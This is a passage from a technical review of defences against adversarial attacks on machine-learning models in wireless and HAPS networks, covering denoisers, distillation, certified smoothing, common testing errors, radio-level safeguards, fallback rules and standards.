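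The denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours to train, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training, but it needs more computation once deployed. Assuming standard Transformer layers, it performs roughly 300 million multiplications per block of 1,024 samples, more than ten times as many as the classifier. Processing every block at a million samples per second would take about 300 billion multiplications a second. An embedded graphics processor could do this, but the power draw would matter more on a small drone than on a HAPS.

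### Beam predictors

Earlier work on beam prediction relied on retraining and distillation. *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models* (2022) compared the two in three simulated settings. In a 2.5 GHz indoor scenario, PGD produced the following mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| Attack limit | No defence | Adversarial retraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
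| 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 2.58 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 | 1.03 | 2.55 |
| 0.08 | 5.14 | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| 0.10 | 6.79 | 3.32 | 2.65 |

The paper concludes that distillation resists stronger attacks better. However, the distilled model's error hardly changed as the limit more than tripled, which suggests that the attack could not find a useful gradient, and the paper notes that distillation pushes gradients towards zero. At the lowest limit, the distilled model had more than twice the error of the undefended one, so an operator would give up a good deal of accuracy for protection that a better attack might remove. The paper also explains distillation with the class-probability formula above, although its beam predictor outputs continuous values, not classes.

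Distillation looked better in the 60 GHz outdoor scenario, where it cut the error under the basic iterative method from 11.9 to 5.6 at a limit of 0.10. Khan and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs examples of every likely attack and that distillation fails against large perturbations. Their defence is a variational autoencoder, a denoiser that compresses each input to a probability distribution instead of a single point.

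### Power allocation and the Carlini-Wagner claim

In *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put a denoising autoencoder in front of a model that allocates power based on user positions. They simulated the same kind of four-cell network as Manoj and colleagues, with 20 users. They trained the autoencoder on clean positions and on positions altered by PGD attacks of one strength. The attacker did not know about the autoencoder.

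When PGD shifted each user's position by up to 103 m, one undefended model exceeded the power limit in 99.3 percent of cases, and the autoencoder cut this to 24.0 percent. With maximum-ratio precoding and shifts of up to 206 m, the autoencoder cut the rate from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent, while adversarial training and distillation barely helped. These shifts are very large for cells 250 m wide. A full 206 m shift would make about four in five evenly spread users appear to be outside their own cell, so a basic position check would catch the attack.

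The cost without an attack depended on the precoding. The table gives the percentage of allocations above the limit.

| Precoding and model | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-ratio, model 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Maximum-ratio, model 2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| M-MMSE, model 1 | 5.3 | 14.6 |
| M-MMSE, model 2 | 9.2 | 20.6 |

These figures don't show whether users were served well, and Sahay and colleagues do not report data rates. All of the autoencoder's layers are linear and the narrowest has 16 units, so it can keep at most 16 independent combinations of the 40 position coordinates. If users' positions within their cells are independent and evenly spread, it must lose at least 60 percent of the variation in those positions. A model given less precise positions may allocate close to the average power every time, which could stay under the limit but serve distant users badly.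 Scaling the powers back to the limit would also remove every infeasible output.

The autoencoder requires little computation. It added 0.87 ms to a calculation that took 1.25 ms, and because it is linear, an engineer could replace all its layers with a single 40-by-40 matrix and an offset.

Sahay and colleagues tested this defence only against FGSM and PGD, so their paper does not support the claim that it works less well against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Khan and colleagues instead criticise tests of this and similar autoencoders for relying on "standard fast gradient methods". That is a fair criticism of the range of attacks, although PGD is considerably stronger than single-step FGSM. To test the claim, researchers would have to adapt Carlini-Wagner to a model without classes, for example by searching for the smallest position shift that pushes the total above the power limit. They would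 also have to run the search through both the autoencoder and the allocator. If they attacked the allocator alone, the autoencoder might look stronger against Carlini-Wagner, as Liu and colleagues' denoiser did.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

A simplified version of the linear autoencoder shows how misleading a test can be. Suppose a filter keeps only 16 of 40 directions in the input, and the model's gradient is spread evenly over all 40. If an attacker ignores the filter and follows the full gradient, the filter removes most of the perturbation and cuts the shift in the output to 40 percent of its unfiltered size. The attacker then appears to need 8 dB more power to cause the same shift.

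An attacker who knows the filter puts all the energy into the 16 directions that pass through it. The shift is then 63 percent of its former size, so the attacker needs only 4 dB more. Half of the apparent protection depended on the attacker not knowing the filter. Adapting the attack takes one extra matrix multiplication per gradient.

Sahay and colleagues excluded this attacker because outsiders rarely know every processing step in a base station. That assumption is reasonable for some attackers, and keeping a defence secret may delay them. It is less safe for a drone, because anyone who captures one may get the filter along with the model. An assessor should therefore test against attackers who know the defence and attackers who don't, and report the results separately.

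An adaptive test must suit the defence. For a denoiser, the tester calculates gradients through the denoiser and the model together. For a step such as rounding, the tester uses an approximate gradient to calculate the attack but keeps the real step when measuring the damage. For smoothing or any other random defence, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. For a detector, the attack must try to fool both the detector and the main model at once.

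### Retraining the CSI feedback network

Zhai and colleagues tested their defence against pilot injection by freezing the defended network and training a new attack generator against it. To build the defence, they left the phone's channel estimator unchanged and retrained the encoder and decoder that compress and reconstruct its estimate. For each batch, they updated the attack generator twice to increase the reconstruction error, then updated the encoder and decoder once to reduce it, weighting clean and attacked pilots equally.

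Without an attack, the original network had an NMSE of −10.83 dB and a rate of 3.290 bit/s/Hz. The table gives the results under attack, with rates in bit/s/Hz and the PSR measured at the transmitters.

| Attacker's direct wave | PSR | NMSE, original network | NMSE, retrained network | Rate, original | Rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the scattering | −4 dB | 0.84 dB | −2.31 dB | 2.429 | 2.586 |
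| 10 times the scattering | 0 dB | 4.64 dB | 1.36 dB | 1.684 | 2.251 |
| 2.5 times the scattering | −4 dB | −0.20 dB | −2.72 dB | 2.527 | 2.555 |
| 2.5 times the scattering | 0 dB | 3.85 dB | 0.06 dB | 1.822 | 2.294 |
| None | −4 dB | −8.4 dB | −10.8 dB | 3.217 | 3.293 |
| None | 0 dB | −6.5 dB | −9.2 dB | 3.144 | 3.244 |

Retraining lowered the NMSE by 2.40 to 3.79 dB, but this fell far short of restoring normal performance when the attacker had a direct path to the phone. In the first row, the network recovered only 18 percent of the lost data rate. In the third row, lowering the NMSE by 2.5 dB raised the data rate by just 1 percent. A drone with a clear line of sight to the attacker would be in one of these harder cases.

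In the first row's conditions, the old attack generator produced an NMSE of only −3.55 dB on the retrained network, so testing with it instead of the new one would have put the gain at 4.39 dB rather than 3.15 dB. Zhai and colleagues also trained a universal perturbation against the defended network, and in this case it did slightly more damage than the new generator, with an NMSE of −2.06 dB. An assessor should run several attacks and use the worst result.

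In a separate comparison, each version received the same amount of extra training under the first row's conditions and was then tested against a newly trained attack.

| Extra training | NMSE under attack |
|---|---|
| Clean pilots only | 2.46 dB |
| Pilots with Gaussian noise | 2.32 dB |
| Pilots attacked by a fixed generator | 1.15 dB |
| Pilots attacked by a generator that keeps learning | −2.25 dB |

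Adding noise gave almost no protection, and training against a fixed attacker gave little. Extra training on clean pilots reduced the error under normal conditions from −10.83 to −12.28 dB, but the error under attack was larger than in the main test. Designers who optimise only for normal conditions could make a model more vulnerable without noticing.

With no attack, the defence's mixed training raised the NMSE from −12.28 to −10.29 dB, and training on attacked pilots alone raised it to −7.33 dB. Under attack at a PSR of 0 dB, training on attacked pilots alone gave a lower NMSE than mixed training (−0.72 against 1.31 dB). It also gave a lower rate (1.871 against 2.266 bit/s/Hz), so choosing the defence by NMSE would have given users a slower link.

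Retraining adds no computation in flight, but the encoder runs in the phones, so an operator would have to update phones and base stations together. In the main test, each network was tested only on the channel type and attack power used in its training. A HAPS operator would have to choose training conditions without knowing where an attacker will be or how much power they will use.

### Common testing errors

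| Error in the test | How it shows in the results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tester calculates the attack without the defence | A stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one | AutoAttack and PGD on the generative denoiser |
| The defence hides the gradient from the attack | The error stays level as the attack limit rises, or a surrogate attack does more damage than one using the model itself | The distilled beam predictor |
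| The attack stops too soon | More steps or new starting points keep lowering accuracy, or a higher limit does less damage | Five of the six drone policies that Panda and colleagues attacked with PGD |
| The training attacker never changes | Protection shrinks when a new attack targets the finished model | The feedback network trained on a fixed generator |
| A useless output can pass the test | Failures fall even without an attack, and the paper reports no measure of service | The power allocator with maximum-ratio precoding |
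| The test has no clean run | Nobody can separate the attack's effect from that of a new channel | The meta-learning comparison |
| The tester chooses settings using the test attacks | The chosen setting does well on those attacks but has no results on others | The generative denoiser's value of $t$ |

Without a comparison with noise of equal power, testers can't tell whether the defence resists attacks or only makes the model better at handling ordinary noise. They can catch several of these errors by raising the attack's power until the perturbation swamps the signal. If accuracy never falls to the level of random guessing, the attack is not working properly.

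### What a certified bound covers

Randomised smoothing avoids the search for the best attack, because its guarantee covers every perturbation up to a certain size. Suppose the classifier gives the same label with probability $p$ when each real input value receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given $p$, the most fragile classifier has a flat decision boundary at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority until a perturbation moves the input across that boundary. Any other classifier with the same $p$ tolerates at least as much, so the guaranteed radius is

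$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Take a block of 128 complex samples with an average power of 1, smoothing noise of 0.25 per real value, and $p=0.99$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$, the radius is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$. The whole block has a norm of $\sqrt{128}=11.3$, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to a PSR of

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.58}{11.3}\approx-26\ \text{dB}$$

at the model's input. Each complex sample receives noise in both its real and imaginary parts, with a total power of $2\times0.25^2=0.125$. The smoothing noise alone therefore leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 dB. If the signal already arrived at 10 dB, the combined ratio would be about 6.5 dB.

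A PSR of −26 dB is well below the −10 dB at which Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved a recogniser's accuracy. A stronger guarantee needs more noise:

| Guaranteed PSR | Noise per real value | Signal-to-noise ratio left by smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| −26 dB | 0.25 | 9 dB |
| −20 dB | 0.49 | 3 dB |
| −10 dB | 1.54 | −7 dB |

At the same $p$, each extra decibel of protection lowers signal quality by a decibel. To guarantee the label at −10 dB, the receiver would need to add noise almost five times as strong as the signal, and few classifiers would still give the same label 99 percent of the time with that much noise. The receiver needs so much because the attacker has a 24 dB advantage over random noise, as in the linear example.

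The receiver must also estimate $p$ by running the classifier repeatedly. To show with 99.9 percent confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. Doing this for every block at a million samples per second takes 5.4 million classifications a second. A HAPS that monitors spectrum could instead certify only a few important decisions, such as whether an unfamiliar transmitter is licensed.

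The guarantee means only that the label won't change, so a wrong label can be certified too. It applies to class labels, not directly to a list of powers or a channel estimate. In beam selection, the guarantee may be weakest for a user midway between two beams, even though either beam would serve that user equally well. Each label may come up about half the time, which reduces the guaranteed radius to almost zero.

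## Safeguards in the receiver, the network and operations

An operator can also limit an attack without making the model more robust. Sanon and colleagues argue that most operators should prefer this, because robust models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In an example they borrow, a model is right 95 percent of the time and 1 percent of its inputs are adversarial. Even if every attack succeeds, the model is right 94.05 percent of the time, so a robust replacement has to do at least that well to be worthwhile.

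The example treats all errors as equally harmful and spreads the attacks evenly over time. An attacker could instead alter every input to a beam selector for ten minutes, and the long-run average would hide the damage. Sanon and colleagues also estimate that a robust model takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary one, whereas ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven times. A better reason for safeguards outside the model is that training can't recover information that an attacker has already corrupted.

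| Safeguard | Entry point it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and authentication | Forged messages from outsiders | Interference with pilots, false reports from valid phones, captured drones |
| Secret pilots | Interference calculated from the pilots in advance | Ordinary jamming, relayed pilots, anyone who holds the secret |
| Null-steering | Signals added from another direction | An attacker close to the user, false reports |
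| Frequency hopping | Signals added on one known frequency | Wideband signals, a captured drone that holds the hop sequence |
| Plausibility checks | Large lies in reports | Small or consistent lies |
| Comparison with a conventional estimator | Perturbations that fool only the learned estimator | Interference that corrupts the pilots for both |
| Rule-based fallback | Lasting damage through the learned controller | False inputs that also mislead the rules, deliberate triggering |
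| Signed model updates | Models altered on the way to the aircraft | Poisoned training data |

### Pilots, antennas and frequencies

Encryption does not stop interference with pilots. *Toward Security-Resilient Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (2026) models the simplest case, in which the attacker sends the target user's own pilot at the same time as the user. The base station's estimate, before noise, is then

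$$\hat h=h+\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_p}\;c\,g ,$$

where $h$ and $g$ are the user's and attacker's channels, $\rho_p$ and $\rho_e$ are their pilot powers, and $c$ is the correlation between the two pilots. An exact copy gives $c=1$, and the base station sees one combined channel. Zhai and colleagues note that separating the two parts requires additional information.

If the pilot is a secret random sequence of 32 symbols, the attacker has to guess it, and the average of $|c|^2$ falls to 1/32. This weakens the attack by 15 dB. However, an operator can't introduce secret pilots on its own, because 4G and 5G phones generate theirs by published rules. Downlink pilots also serve every user in the cell, so every subscriber would have to know the secret.

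An attacker can also relay a secret pilot without knowing its contents. In ordinary 4G, a copy that arrives within the guard interval of 4.7 microseconds looks like an echo, so the relayed path can be up to 1.4 km longer than the direct one. *A Survey of Physical-layer Authentication Enhanced by Emerging Spatial Domain Technologies* (2026) lists time-shifted pilots and asynchronous transmission as countermeasures, but these mainly prevent accidental collisions between cells, and an attacker who can follow the schedule can shift its own transmissions to match.

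Null-steering uses several antennas to cancel signals from an unwanted direction. A common method chooses the antenna weights

$$w=\frac{R^{-1}a}{a^{H}R^{-1}a},$$

where $a$ is the array's response to the user and $R$ is the covariance of interference and noise across the antennas. These weights keep the user's signal at full strength and minimise everything else. With 64 antennas and perfect knowledge of $R$, they would weaken even a perturbation with a tenth of the noise power by 17 dB more than an ordinary beam does. In practice the receiver has to measure $R$, which is easiest while the user is silent. An attacker who transmits only when the user does is therefore harder to cancel, and one standing next to the user is nearly impossible to cancel without losing the user as well.

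Svistunov and colleagues describe a simulation of this method for satellite ground stations and say that it might extend to HAPS. In another simulation they describe, a 196-antenna HAPS array steered nulls towards known ground cells to reduce the platform's own interference, which improved the signal-to-interference ratio of ground-network users by up to 10 dB. Steering nulls towards known cells is easier than finding a hidden attacker.

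Frequency hopping forces the attacker to find the signal again after each hop. Hjaiji and colleagues give rates of 10,000 to 50,000 hops a second for military radios and 1,000 to 5,000 for software-defined ones. In the earlier example, an attacker directly below the platform responded at least 53 microseconds late to a user 50 km away. At 10,000 hops a second, the attacker would miss more than half of each hop, but only about 5 percent at 1,000. An attacker could also cover all the channels at once, which takes 17 dB more power if there are 50 of them.

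Ahmad and Alouini warn that a platform's long stay over one area lets an adversary learn the hop sequence faster. A sequence generated by a secure cipher stays unpredictable no matter how long the attacker listens, but capturing a drone may reveal the key. Ordinary phones can't follow a private sequence, so hopping suits the command link better than the phone service.

### Checks on reports and estimates

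A HAPS can check some reports against geometry. In free space, the path loss at 2 GHz differs by only 8 dB between a user directly below and one 50 km from the platform. A reported gain well above the free-space value indicates a fault or a deliberate false report. Understated gains are harder to catch, because walking indoors can weaken a signal by 20 dB. The 11 dB understatement in the earlier two-user power example would pass this check.

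Signal timing gives a rough check on the position a phone reports. A 4G base station adjusts a phone's timing in steps equivalent to about 78 m of distance. For a user 30 km from the point below the platform, one step corresponds to about 94 m on the ground. Directly below the platform, the first step covers a circle of 1.8 km radius, so the check would miss most false positions there. A modified phone can also shift its timing to match a false position.

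Drones can check satellite navigation against cameras and motion sensors. Svistunov and colleagues describe one spoofing detector that does this. They also describe a small neural-network detector whose developers reported that it could run on a drone's embedded hardware. Such checks work best against sudden jumps in position. Panda's simulated attacker, described earlier, avoided most alarms by keeping each false position below the detection threshold.

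A receiver with a learned channel estimator can run a conventional one beside it and raise an alarm when their estimates differ. If the conventional estimate has an NMSE of −10 dB, the learned one has −20 dB, and their errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is about −9.6 dB even without an attack. An attack that raises the learned estimator's error fivefold, to −13 dB, increases that difference by 1.3 dB. The comparison would detect a severe failure but could easily miss this attack. It would also fail against Zhai and colleagues' pilot injection, which already passes through a conventional estimator.

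### A fallback rule for beam selection

When a check fails, the network needs a safe alternative. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that can switch models or temporarily return to a conventional procedure. For beam prediction, 3GPP studied a metric that counts how often the best measured beams appear among the model's top predictions over recent checks.

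Such a rule could work as follows for Khan and colleagues' predictor, which chooses among 128 beams. Every half second, the base station runs a full 10 ms sweep and checks whether the best beam is among the predictor's top three. If three or more checks in a block of ten fail, the base station switches to a full sweep every 100 ms for at least a minute while the predictor continues in the background. The predictor takes over again once it has failed no more than one of its last ten checks.

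Khan and colleagues' top-three accuracies give the following probabilities, assuming that failures are independent and that no one has tampered with the check sweeps. The PSR is calculated from reported signal strengths, as in their tests.

| Failures needed in ten checks | False alarms per user per day | Alarm per block at −20 dB | At −10 dB | At 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 18% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
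| 4 | 0.35 | 5% | 76% | Over 99.9% |

An attack may begin just after a block starts, so up to ten seconds can pass before the first full block under attack ends. This delay is acceptable for a HAPS whose beams drift slowly. A drone passing 100 m above the ground array crosses a beam every 0.16 seconds and would need a much faster check, such as measuring the two neighbouring beams.

The false alarms have little effect on one user but add up across a cell. If the predictor normally runs every 100 ms, the predictor and the check sweeps together take about 3 percent of the cell's time, while fallback takes 10 percent. With 100 users and a threshold of three failures, at least one user would be in fallback about 53 percent of the time. Fallback would then use up about half of the time that the learned predictor saves. Raising the threshold to four would reduce fallback to about 2 percent of the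 time, but the rule would miss more attacks. Real failures also cluster, for example when a user walks behind a building, so an operator should set the threshold from recorded data.

An attacker can trigger the rule by sending copied pilots during the check sweeps, as in the earlier attack on a conventional sweep. Three well-timed bursts in one block would put the cell into fallback for at least a minute. A phone that reports three false results could do the same. The cell would immediately lose 7 percent of its time, and the attacker may also prefer the conventional sweep as a target.

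The operator can limit how often one user may trigger fallback and check whether nearby users have the same failure before changing the whole cell. The minimum stay of one minute also stops the attacker from making the controller switch back and forth every few seconds. These measures do not detect an attacker who causes only two failures in every ten checks.

False gain reports can similarly mislead a power controller. An operator could compare delivered data rates with the rates expected from the reported gains, and fall back to a fixed division of power if they don't match. A formula that uses the same false gains would be a poor fallback.

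Monitoring can also miss an ordinary change in conditions. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues simulated a move from one kind of urban channel to a simpler one. The old model's score could rise after the change, even though switching to the right model improved the score by about 10 percent. A rule that switches models only when the score falls would therefore keep the wrong model.

A late response can cancel most of the benefit of fallback. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated a cell whose conditions changed just as one of 150 new controllers took over. The table gives the average total shortfall in service for three ways of handling the change.

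| Response | No delay | Five control steps late | Forty steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new controller | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Return to the old controller when performance crosses a threshold | 20.5 | 46.3 | Not stated |
| Blend the two controllers and back off when the new one becomes unstable | 7.6 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

The test shows that an operator should measure the whole delay, including the time to detect the problem and deliver the command. It doesn't set a deadline for real networks, because the steps have no fixed length in milliseconds and the test did not include an attacker. Kumar also points out that authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking a genuine fallback command. Each device therefore needs a conventional mode that it can enter by itself after a timeout.

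### Constraints and recommendations for a HAPS

Ahmad and Alouini report that a typical solar fixed-wing HAPS can carry 5 to 15 kg of payload and supply it with 50 to 250 W, while airships can carry more. A defence that draws 20 W through a 12-hour night uses 240 Wh. Storing that energy takes about half a kilogram of the best battery cells Ahmad and Alouini list, which is a tenth of a 5 kg payload. Heat also limits computing, because thin air carries little of it away. Hjaiji and colleagues estimate that fast frequency hopping raises power consumption by 40 to 60 percent, but they don't specify whether this applies to the radio or the whole payload.

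A HAPS flight can last for months, which gives an attacker time to record signals, train a surrogate model and test small perturbations. Operators can replace the hardware between flights, which is impossible for most satellites, but during a flight they can update only the software. A model with 200,000 parameters, at 32 bits per parameter, takes about six seconds to send over a 1 Mbit/s link. A model with a billion parameters takes more than four hours, even at 16 bits per parameter, and an unreliable link could interrupt the transfer.

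Hjaiji and colleagues recommend signed updates and regular integrity checks. The platform should also reject old versions, since an attacker could resend a genuine but vulnerable model. It should keep a conventional mode that works without the ground link. Integrity checks can also detect accidental corruption, because atmospheric neutrons at this altitude can flip bits in the memory that holds a model.

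The same paper ranks encryption, authentication and basic intrusion detection as most ready to deploy, followed by frequency hopping and directional antennas, with advanced AI defences last. The ranking is based on the maturity of the technology, not on tests by the authors. The paper mentions laboratory tests of frequency-hopping radios in simulated stratospheric conditions but provides no data.

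Ahmad and Alouini recommend null-steering, frequency hopping or spatial diversity against jammers, and authenticated navigation signals against spoofing, but they did not test these measures. Svistunov and colleagues review tests of anti-jamming and anti-spoofing methods, mostly in simulation, but they describe no test of a safeguard against adversarial perturbations on a HAPS.

### Binding requirements and guidance

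3GPP specifications bind equipment makers that claim conformance, usually through contracts or national rules. Its study reports are only guidance.

| Document | Status | Relevance to learned radio functions |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP TS 33.501 | Requirements for 5G equipment | Protects the integrity of configuration messages, but not of layers below the one that encrypts them |
| 3GPP TS 38.331, Release 19 | Requirements for 5G equipment | Defines signalling to configure and monitor learned beam management and channel prediction |
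| 3GPP TR 38.843 | Study report | Describes ways to measure model performance and manage models |
| 3GPP Release 20 work on CSI compression | In progress, due to continue through 2027 | Covers matching of encoders and decoders from different suppliers |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Baseline for consumer devices | Not written for an airborne base station |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal systems, guidance for others | General controls for access, logging and incident response |
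| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | General advice on managing AI risks |

Release 19's work programme also includes fallback, but Kumar found no limit on how long fallback may take. A fast command sent through the unprotected lower layers would need its own protection against forgery and replay. In October 2025, a 3GPP radio group asked the security group which lower-layer control information needs protection, without mentioning AI specifically.

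Open RAN has a similar gap. According to *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the O-RAN Alliance's rules for controller applications don't yet specify how to test, certify or roll back AI security applications. The paper proposes specifications for signing, attestation and rollback, with conformance tests by 2028. For now, an operator who wants a model tested against attacks and a guaranteed fallback time has to write both requirements into the supplier's contract.
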